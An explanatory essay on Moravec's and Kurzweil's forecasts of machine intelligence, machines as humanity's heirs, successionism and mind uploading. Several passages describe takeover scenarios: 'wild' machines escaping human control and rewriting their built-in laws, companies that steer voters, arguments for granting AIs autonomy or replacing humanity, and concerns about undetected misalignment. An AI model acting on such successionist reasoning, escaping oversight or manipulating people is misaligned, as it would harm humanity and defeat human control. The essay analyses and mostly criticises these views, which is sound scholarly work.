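# Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil on machine descendants, mind uploading and merging with AI

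## Who Moravec and Kurzweil are and why they expected machines to overtake people

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who did most of his work at Carnegie Mellon University. Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and AI researcher, now at Google. Both have argued since the 1980s that machines will match and then far exceed human intelligence, probably before the middle of the twenty-first century. Both deny that this has to mean the end of humanity. Moravec set out his case in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil's main books on it are *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

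Between them, Moravec and Kurzweil proposed three ways for humanity to continue. In descent, intelligent machines, which Moravec calls "mind children", carry on as humanity's offspring. In uploading, a person's mind moves from the brain to a computer. In merger, Kurzweil's proposal, people connect their brains to AI, so that one mind is partly biological and partly not. All three assume the same forecast about machines, which depends heavily on how much computing a brain does and how fast computing gets cheaper.

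Moravec came to the subject in the 1970s while writing a thesis at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a very slow mobile robot that could see. Each camera image held about a million points. In his preface to *Robot*, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls that the laboratory's computer took seconds just to touch every point and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough for full intelligence and lacked only the right programs, but Moravec decided that they were about a million times too slow.

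Kurzweil came to forecasting through developing products. He led the teams that built a machine that read print aloud, for which they also developed text recognition in any font. He also led development of a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano and an early large-vocabulary speech recognizer. Kurzweil says he noticed in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and began charting technology trends so that he could design for the computers of a few years ahead. His forecasts of human-level AI grew out of those charts.

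### The eye as a yardstick for the brain

Moravec needed a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers already knew how to program. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina does this roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image. So:

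1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the retina alone does the work of 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). To extend this to the whole brain, he had to estimate how much more computing the brain does than the retina. In *Mind Children* he scaled by the number of neurons, used a factor of about 10,000, and got 10 trillion instructions per second. In *Robot* he scaled by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

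The result is an estimate of the computing power that efficient programs would need to do the same job as the brain's circuits. It allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate a real one. As a check, he compared his figure with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured how much Kasparov could apply, so the comparison is weak support for the estimate.

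The journal that ran the article also published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), with criticism from the economist Robin Hanson and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, among others. Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also counted signals instead of useful results, and got about 10¹⁶ a second for the cortex, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, and evolution should get the most computation out of either. Against counting signals, he wrote that only the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it." He granted that the retina might do more or less work for its size than the rest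 of the brain, so his estimate could be off in either direction.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back at how his forecasts had moved:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for a human-level machine | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, in about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
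| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998–99, *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer, by about 2030 |

Moravec's other texts give slightly different dates. The preface to *Robot* gives a forty-year forecast for both books, or about 2028 and 2038, and the journal article puts cheap hardware in the 2020s. Between 1974 and 1998 the target grew a hundredfold and his predicted date slipped by more than four decades, much of that because the crash programmes he had hoped for never came. After 1988 the date held fairly steady because computing got cheaper faster than he had assumed.

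If computing power sets the pace of AI, the field's slow progress from 1960 to 1990, when computers improved so much, needs explaining. In *Power and Presence* (1998), his summary of a chapter of *Robot*, Moravec answers that AI researchers did not benefit from the improvement. Their budgets shrank as fast as prices, from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, which he equates with the brainpower of an insect. Once budgets bottomed out around 1990, the machines sped up, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

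### The law of accelerating returns

To explain why the price trend should last, Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the results of one stage to build the next. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and success attracts money, which speeds the process further. Any single technology follows an S-curve, in which it improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off, and engineers move to another. The steady shrinking of transistors on chips, known as Moore's law, was by his count the fifth such technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

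The essay expresses this as a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and multiplies the right side of the second equation, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential. (The closed formula he prints has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but solving the equations directly gives the double exponential.) Because c₂ is constant, the model assumes that a unit of computing power yields as much new knowledge late in the process as early on, however hard the remaining problems are. A critic who expects ideas to get harder to find will reject that assumption.

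For the brain, Kurzweil counted connections:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ per second

This figure is 200 times Moravec's 100 trillion (10¹⁴). Like Sandberg's, it counts events in the brain, whether or not an efficient program would need them all. The disagreement affects the dates less than its size suggests, because a factor of 200 is only about 7.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every year, the higher figure delays the forecast by less than eight years. This is why neither Moravec nor Kurzweil worried much about being wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

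Kurzweil's figure has moved too. Kurzweil's epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹, and in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) he was back at 2 × 10¹⁶, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by around 2020. By 2024 he had come down to about 10¹⁴, Moravec's number. The change flatters his record. Discussing the 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday, he put the latest machine on his graph at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, so that $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10¹⁴. Against the new figure the hardware has arrived, and Moravec's date of about 2030 was slightly late. Against the old one it was still short by a factor of about 150. (Operations on an AI chip are also simpler than the instructions Moravec was counting, so neither comparison is exact.)

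Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it by text will be unable to tell it from a person. He treats this as the mark of human-level AI. Around 2045 he expects the Singularity, by which he means the time when merging with AI multiplies human intelligence about a millionfold.

The second date is less well supported than the first. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. All human brains together do about 10²⁶ calculations per second. On the 2005 book's projections, the computers the world builds each year match that total in the early 2030s and exceed it a billion times over in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil put the Singularity at the later point. AI Impacts could find no reason why a billion should be the threshold, or why the events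 of the 2030s would not be disruptive enough to count as the Singularity.

The projected rate of improvement is also a problem. In the reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which requires a doubling about every six months. Kurzweil reports in 2024 that the doubling time is about sixteen months, longer than the one year he gave in 2001. At that pace, $1,000 would buy roughly 10¹⁹ in 2045, about a ten-millionth of the 2005 projection. Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date, which still works because his target now requires far less hardware. A millionfold increase on a brain of 10¹⁴ calculations per second is 10²⁰, which would cost under $10,000 in 2045 at the sixteen-month pace.

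### Is computing power really the bottleneck?

In the 1998 commentary, Hanson asked why hardware should determine the pace of AI progress. Moravec's examples of progress were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited what could be done in them. They had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knows, and there was no particular reason to expect abilities on those problems to improve in step with computer speed.

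Moravec replied that McCarthy and the other founders had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. Most intelligence is unconscious, he wrote, and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec's claim about hardware also covered the work of acquiring that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received 100 trillion operations a second overnight, but he thought that under existing conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI."

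He then built a toy model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, and computing power per dollar doubles yearly. Each computer reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If all but ten researchers are fired and the savings are spent on the remaining machines, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make the discoveries in time, because progress takes a great deal of trial and error and some luck. Hanson answered that the model must then include the number of trials AI needs and the cost of each. It includes neither, which is the main gap in the forecast. Moravec accepted that discovery is a separate requirement and assumed that it would keep pace with the hardware.

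Kurzweil made a similar assumption. He called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, using tools that were improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of that work with the pace of hardware progress, so he did not show that the software and hardware would arrive together.

The software did come, but from a different approach. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, date from the 1950s. In 1964 the pioneer Frank Rosenblatt told the teenage Kurzweil that networks with many layers should work much better, though Rosenblatt had not tried this. According to Kurzweil, the approach languished until the mid-2010s, when hardware was finally cheap enough; between 1969 and 2016 the computing power that a dollar buys rose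 about 2.8 billion times. That is strong evidence for Moravec's view over McCarthy's. Hanson's point still holds in a different form, because the programs did need vast knowledge, but they got it by training on enormous quantities of human writing, which only fast machines could process. Kurzweil had predicted in 2001 that computers would read the world's literature, though he found copying the brain a more compelling approach.

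### Reasoning arrived before the robots

Moravec's worst predictions were about his own field, robotics. In the 1998 preface he admitted that there were "still no mobile utility robots to help us around the house," which he called the one big exception to the success of his near-term projections. The companies he had counted on in 1988 had found no customers and folded. He now predicted factory vehicles that could find their way in unmapped areas by about 2000, small home vacuum robots by 2005, and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010.

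Moravec predicted four generations of universal robots, each lasting a decade and each with the abilities of a more advanced animal. The first would have a lizard's sense of space, the second a mouse's adaptability, the third a monkey's imagination and the fourth human reasoning. He derived the ten-year spacing by matching each animal's brain size to the rising power of computers. Counting from 2010, the mouselike generation would arrive in the 2020s and human reasoning in the 2040s.

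Robot vacuum cleaners arrived when Moravec expected them. iRobot's Roomba went on sale in 2002, although the early models navigated mostly by bumping into things and had little of the spatial awareness he had in mind. His universal robot has not arrived. In 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but people do not yet commonly buy a machine that can do any household chore.

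Meanwhile, the last stage in Moravec's sequence arrived early. Moravec expected robots to lead progress in AI because they cannot avoid the hard problems. He told Hanson that a desktop computer's user can do the seeing and handling, but for a robot "the hard parts are front and center," so each improvement would pay for itself in a growing robot industry. Language models instead learned without a body, from text that people had already written, and by 2024 they were writing essays and computer code and passing bar exams.

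So Moravec was wrong about the order because he underrated how far reasoning could get by itself. He partly knew the reason, having already observed in *Mind Children* that adult reasoning tests are easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 has held up much better. He recalled on Science Friday that after he first published it, Stanford held a conference on the forecast, where the average guess was a hundred years. In a 2018 survey, AI experts still gave a date of about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029, and it later got as early as 2026. Kurzweil joked that this put him among the people with slow timelines.

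## Moravec's case for machines as humanity's heirs

Moravec expected machines to become better than people at everything, and thought they could then, "rather quickly", displace humanity from existence. This did not alarm him much, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. Moravec's synopsis of *Robot* gives the argument in a paragraph. In steps, it runs:

1. Barring cataclysms, people will build machines as intelligent as themselves, because every advance towards them rewards whoever makes it.
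2. Those machines will outperform people and take over their essential roles.
3. The machines will be humanity's progeny, since people will have made them in their own likeness.
4. Parents should want their children to flourish, even when the children surpass them.
5. So people should give the machines every advantage, and "bow out when we can no longer contribute."

Moravec never states the point about parents outright. He relies on how readers already feel about children.

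The way robots develop makes Moravec confident that these machines will come. Robots, like aeroplanes, imitate something that already exists in nature, and each improvement has a rough counterpart in animal evolution and finds buyers. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 Wired profile of Moravec, records the sequence he had in mind. People buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, then one with added intelligence, without anybody ever deciding to replace humanity.

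Moravec regards machines as humanity's offspring because they can inherit its culture, even without its genes. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) describes learning as a faster kind of evolution. Genes took billions of years to accumulate their information, while people pass on discoveries by example and language within a lifetime. He argues that once machines can think as well as people, human culture can continue without human biology. He writes that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "a second-rate kind of robot", which only "human chauvinists" would prefer.

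### A pension from birth

Moravec wanted humanity to have a long and comfortable retirement before giving way to machines, and *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) explains how to pay for it.

Robots produce goods but do not buy them, which becomes a problem as they take over farming and manufacturing. People can still earn a living by serving and amusing one another, but those services depend on customers who earn wages in farming and manufacturing. When those jobs disappear, so does the money that paid for the services. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. Shareholders would still collect dividends, so society might divide into hereditary owners and the people who serve them. Moravec expected the majority to vote that system out.

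James Albus, who headed automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec proposed extending Social Security, the American state pension. The government would tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec says he came to support redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes", because there is no point in rewarding people for harder work when machines will outdo them.

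The pension lasts only while people control the companies that pay for it. Moravec's first safeguard was to let only humans vote. He had few qualms about keeping very superior minds in what he called "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers can build a robot to enjoy its role. He would also build the law into the machines. A robot company's planning software may be immensely powerful, but a much simpler part of the program determines which outcomes it pursues. That part would contain an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, perhaps all of corporate law with human rights included. Such a company would have no desire to cheat, but it might interpret the rules creatively, so people would need time to tune them. Other clauses would make companies act together against a rogue company and split up if they grew too large.

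Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

He also predicts that companies competing for human customers will build ever better models of human psychology, until they can steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers." He does not seem to consider this a problem, but those customers are also the voters who are supposed to keep the companies under control. A company that can steer what people buy can probably also steer how they vote, in which case denying robots the vote gives humans very little protection.

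### Tame machines, wild machines and Exes

"Tame" machines are those that people have induced to protect and support humans. Moravec expected this arrangement to last "for a while", but he thought the future belonged to "wild" machines, which are beyond human constraints.

They would arise from ordinary business. High taxes on large or dangerous facilities would push companies to do their research in space. If the parent company then failed, its research division would carry on with nobody in charge. The result, Moravec told Platt, is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." Such a division would still have its built-in laws, but they would rarely apply away from humans and taxes, and they would matter less each time it redesigned itself.

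Moravec expected that some humans would also transform themselves, once people could replace every part of the body and brain with something better. This worried him because humans, unlike the machines, would have no corporate law built into them. He thought people would transform themselves secretly if governments banned it, but that if governments allowed it freely, transformed humans of enormous power might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

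His compromise lets people on Earth improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants more must give up legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, the person gets complete freedom in space and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home there. Voters might also let one copy of the person stay on Earth, with its psychology altered so that it prefers to stay. Moravec called these former humans Exes, and used the same word for the orphaned company divisions.

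The freedom is risky. Space has fewer rules and more competition than Earth, so development there is faster. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and its materials, energy and useful thoughts would then serve another's goals. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who waited too long on Earth before leaving. A few might escape beyond the solar system. Others could agree in advance on the terms of their absorption, which he compared to Faust taking bids for his soul.

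Moravec did expect some decency to survive. Exes would live very long and could remember billions of acquaintances, so a good reputation would be valuable. Each might also keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles while the rest of its design changed. But the constitutions would evolve too, as Exes with effective ones multiplied and others died out. Honesty would last because it benefits beings that can trade with one another. It is much less clear how Exes would benefit from kindness to ordinary humans, who would have almost nothing to offer them.

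Moravec did not expect them to last. He told Platt that the machines in space would outgrow those on Earth and eventually want the planet, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless." He added that the machines would take an interest in their origins and could recreate human civilization in simulation. In the 1993 article he had suggested extending the companies' police clauses into a planetary defence, but that would set the slower tame machines against the faster wild ones. So by his own forecast, machines that human voters no longer control would eventually end the pension.

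### The claim that all paths converge

Moravec proposed that people could join the machines by uploading themselves, but he did not think it would matter in the end whether they did. He argued this in *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* (1988), in a passage that Hanson posted to a mailing list in 2000.

Moravec argued that an immortal being must keep changing to survive because its competitors keep improving, and that it does not choose the direction of those changes. Given enough time, they replace everything it started with, so it loses itself as surely as if it had died. Because the same pressures act on every survivor, beings that began very differently grow alike, as unrelated species do in convergent evolution. Moravec concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on alone or alongside "direct transcriptions of ourselves". In *After Life* he describes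 how uploaded minds might experience the change, trading memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, pointed out in a message Hanson quoted that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, so there might be a niche for beings that refuse to change. They would stagnate instead of perishing.

Moravec's account of the Exes raises another difficulty. He says that no being can foresee the long-term effects of redesigning itself, so each will keep principles that have worked. His example is the bridge, which kept the arch when builders moved from stone to iron. If inherited principles can last through that much redesign, a being's origins may matter for a very long time.

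The convergence claim also undermines the argument about children. If the universe shapes every lineage to the same end, machines descended from another species would turn out just like ours. In the very long run, our machines would carry forward nothing particularly human, and it is hard to see why we should take a parent's pride in them. Moravec can treat them as our heirs only over a shorter period, and over that period it may matter a good deal whether any people accompany them.

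### Children without our values

Moravec calls the machines children because they will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", as quoted in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999). So his case depends on shared values as well as on descent. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher likewise defends creating such beings only if they care about similar issues and have similar interests to ours.

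A human child who rejects everything the parents believe in is still their child, by birth. It is not obvious what would make a machine humanity's child in the same way. Being made by people is not enough, since people also make missiles. Learning from people is a closer tie, and it applies more literally to today's language models, which learn from human writing, than to the robots Moravec imagined. But a machine can know what people value without valuing it. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

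Moravec's answer was that early robots would learn everything from people and so imitate human goals, and that built-in laws would provide the remaining safeguards. This plan is reasonable for tame machines, but less so for the wild ones he expected to inherit the future, because those rewrite themselves.

Even if machines really were our kin, that would not settle whether we should hand power to them. In a 2025 interview with the AI researcher Richard Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that the Nazis were human too, and that if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we would be quite concerned about handing them power.

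When Platt told him that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." A new generation of children does not mean the extinction of its parents, he said, and the robots would be "a continuation of us". But when parents die, their family and species continue. If machines replace people, the species ends too, and only the culture continues. That might satisfy someone who cares most about science and art, but anyone who wants to live, or wants there to be human beings, would lose what they care about.

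In *After Life*, Moravec himself calls the prospect of being upstaged by artificial progeny "disappointing" and asks whether "you and I, personally" could share in their world. He would not have needed to propose uploading if he had thought that having heirs was the same as surviving.

Danaher makes a more modest case for artificial heirs, starting from a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In it, you live a normal lifespan but know that thirty days after your death a catastrophe will kill everyone else. Scheffler thinks many of your projects would lose their value, such as searching for a cancer cure that nobody would be alive to use. Danaher infers that our lives get part of their meaning from those who come after us, and argues that artificial successors could fill that role, perhaps better than biological ones because they would be hardier. His argument requires heirs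 who would care about what we leave them, but it doesn't require us to survive in any sense.

### From forecast to approval

In the 1988 essay, Moravec writes that since change is inevitable, "we should embrace rather than retard it." That does not follow, since death is inevitable too and doctors still try to delay it. Inevitability is a reason to prepare, and the pension and the built-in laws are sensible preparations, but whether to welcome the change is a separate question. Moravec was not certain of it either. He told Platt that his projection was "at least 50 percent probable", which leaves a lot of room for people to choose something else.

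He did have independent reasons for thinking the change good. He argued that sooner or later an asteroid, a disease or an unstable Sun will cause a disaster that biological humans cannot survive, but that transformed beings might. That is a strong reason to want some descendants who can live away from Earth, but it does not show that the people on Earth should disappear. His other reason was that he found the thought of more millennia of "the same old human soap opera" dull, a view many people would not share.

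Platt reports a much harsher verdict from Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, who said that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt does not give Weizenbaum's reasons, but the comparison presumably concerns the idea that superior beings should replace inferior ones. Moravec's plan differs in that he proposed no violence against the people who remained and wanted to support them in comfort. But he also looked forward calmly to a takeover they would never have agreed to.

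The profile contains no direct reply to Weizenbaum. Moravec comes closest when he insists that he did not consider it a demise. When Platt asked about the rights of people who do not love progress, Moravec said that "they'll get used to it!" and that the market would offer robots without forcing them on anyone. That answer is adequate for cleaning robots, but it doesn't cover people who never buy one and still lose the planet when the wild machines arrive.

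### Who defends replacement now

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, gives the closest present-day counterpart to Moravec's argument. He told Patel that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable for four reasons:

- No government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
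- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Moravec explains why each developer would want to continue, but not why nobody could stop them all. Sutton's first point supplies that reason.

Sutton also calls AIs "our offspring", but he treats this as a choice. People can claim the machines as family and be proud, or disown them and be horrified. In a talk abstract, *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure." For Moravec, the kinship is a fact about where the machines come from. Sutton's version is easier to defend because nobody can refute a choice, but for the same reason it offers no argument to someone who chooses differently.

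Sutton is more willing to free the machines than Moravec, who wanted those on Earth kept in bondage. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat reports Sutton's 2023 argument that it may be desirable, even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Patel suggested that people should at least give AIs good values, as they try to do with children. Sutton asked whether any values are universal. Patel thought not, but said parents educate their children anyway. Sutton accepted that parents teach general principles. He added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which fits badly with his view that succession is inevitable.

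The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacement on grounds of welfare in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He does not cite Moravec, and his argument does not depend on machines being our kin or on our replacement being inevitable. If people can create artificial minds that are conscious, free of human vices and much happier than we are, Shiller argues, humanity should arrange its own extinction, without force or suicide, by having fewer biological children or none. He reasons that limited land, energy and effort would support better lives if spent on these minds. We already think it wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small gain to ourselves, and he sees no good reason to treat large benefits to them differently.

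Shiller argues against improving people instead, because starting from scratch will probably be easier and human bodies would still use a lot of resources. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial beings could be more varied and that a few small human communities would be enough.

Shiller argues directly that replacement would be good, so he avoids Moravec's shift from predicting it to approving of it, and he calls the result extinction. But he assumes that designers can give artificial minds any character they choose, and METR's review suggests that they are far from being able to check whether they have succeeded. He also allows that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They might reject the assumption that only the quality of lives matters, not who lives them. *Why I am not a successionist* does so,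 preferring a future in which our actual descendants spread more slowly and with less total welfare.

The idea has some influential supporters. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a party in 2015, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. In the same article, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people believe this but that those who do are in very influential positions. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity. At a symposium he held on the subject in New York, described in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with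 that view.

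## Moving a mind into a machine, and whether the person survives

Moravec wanted to join the machines he saw as humanity's heirs. In *After Life*, he writes that long life loses much of its point for people who spend it "staring stupidly" at machines that describe their discoveries in baby-talk. Transplanting the brain into a robot body would not be enough, because the brain is too slow. Its neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components switch billions of times. So he looked for a way to move the mind out of the brain. He called uploading "transmigration".

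### The operation

The patient lies awake, with only the skull anaesthetized, next to a computer that could run a human mind but has no program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain.

1. The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue, mapping its chemistry and picking up the pulses that pass between neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and feeds it the same inputs as the tissue. Patient and surgeon compare the two sets of outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they nearly match.
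3. The patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the hand override the layer's own signals and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should feel no difference.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the redundant cells and sucks them out.
5. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer.

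Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient has never lost a train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens the eyes of a new body. The patient can now use a speed control to think a thousand times faster, so that a month feels like most of a century, and can store copies in case of accidents.

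In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec offers alternatives "for the squeamish". One is to scan the whole brain at once, without surgery, and build the new person on the spot. Another is a portable computer that watches and listens to its owner for a lifetime, learns to imitate them well enough to fool friends on the phone, and takes over in a robot body when they die. A third uses the corpus callosum, the cable of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres, which surgeons have cut to treat epilepsy with surprisingly few obvious effects. Moravec would connect the cut ends to a computer that at first only relays signals between the hemispheres. In time it would learn to imitate both hemispheres, add messages of its own, and take over as the brain died.

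### Pattern identity and body identity

Moravec knew that many people would say the operation kills the person and produces only a copy. He called their view body identity, meaning that a person continues only if the same bodily material continues. His own view, pattern identity, was that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever material carries it. He wrote that "if the process is preserved, I am preserved" and called the rest "mere jelly."

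The first label is unfair to his opponents. Chalmers (2014), who sets out philosophers' positions in *Mind Uploading*, says that perhaps nobody thinks survival requires exactly the same matter. The philosophers who come closest say that a living brain or organism has to continue. An organism can replace its matter through eating and breathing and still be the same organism, so the turnover of our atoms is no evidence against their view. They would object to the surgery because it kills the organism.

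Pattern identity also supports some of Moravec's methods better than others. The lifelong mimic learns what its owner does and says, but not the full process in the owner's head. A very good mimic might produce the same answers through a different process, in which case it would not be the same person by Moravec's definition.

### The gradual argument

The surgery has the best case, because it proceeds in small steps. The argument for gradual replacement runs:

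1. Each step swaps a piece of the brain for an artificial part that does the same job.
2. A step that preserves function in this way does not end the person.
3. If no single step ends the person, the whole series does not.
4. So the person survives.

The first premise is partly an engineering claim. It would be false if neurons did something no computer can calculate, though there is little evidence that they do. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, so a fixed model would soon become inaccurate. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, that the program can simulate the adaptation too, which takes more detail but is not a different kind of problem.

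A harder problem is that Moravec conceded his estimate of the brain's computing power is probably too low for simulating real neurons. The surgeon's program has to simulate them, matching living tissue signal by signal, so a computer that is only "human equivalent" by that estimate would be too small. Moravec does suggest combining several simulated clumps of neurons into one program that needs less computing power, but that program would reproduce only what the clumps do as a whole, and the neurons inside them would no longer have counterparts.

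Engineers are a long way from uploading a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Its researchers had recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, and then cut the dead tissue into more than 25,000 slices. A human brain has over a million times the volume of that sample. Late in 2025 another team ran a model of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about mice, whereas uploading requires a model of one individual.

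Around 2012, Chalmers guessed that simulating individual cells and their connections very well would take until the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and across the brain, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He meant these figures to be conservative. Moravec's surgeon is a robot, so Moravec was assuming that very capable machines would come first and do much of the work.

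### What the button cannot test

The push-button cannot settle the second premise, the one people worry about, although it is meant to. While the patient holds the button down, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, including those that lead to speech. The patient will therefore report feeling no difference whether or not any experience has been lost.

The philosopher John Searle described how this might go wrong. As the silicon spreads, you find that you are going blind. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you see nothing, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

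Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that the patient's horrified thought, "I'm going blind", would have to happen somewhere in the brain. But the remaining neurons receive their usual inputs and do exactly what they would have done anyway, and the chips do the work of the neurons they replaced. Nothing in the patient's head could be the new thought, so Searle's trapped patient is impossible unless thoughts can occur independently of the brain.

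Experience might also fade without the patient realizing it. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe says and believes that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown. He is rational and his thinking is undamaged, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and finds it even harder to believe that a whole field of experience would vanish with the loss of a single neuron. The remaining possibility is that experience stays the same throughout, in which case the fully artificial brain is conscious too.

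Chalmers acknowledges that this is an argument from plausibility. He also describes a switch that toggles between a neural circuit and a silicon one, much like Moravec's button, and admits that trying it would be pointless because everyone knows beforehand that the subject will notice nothing.

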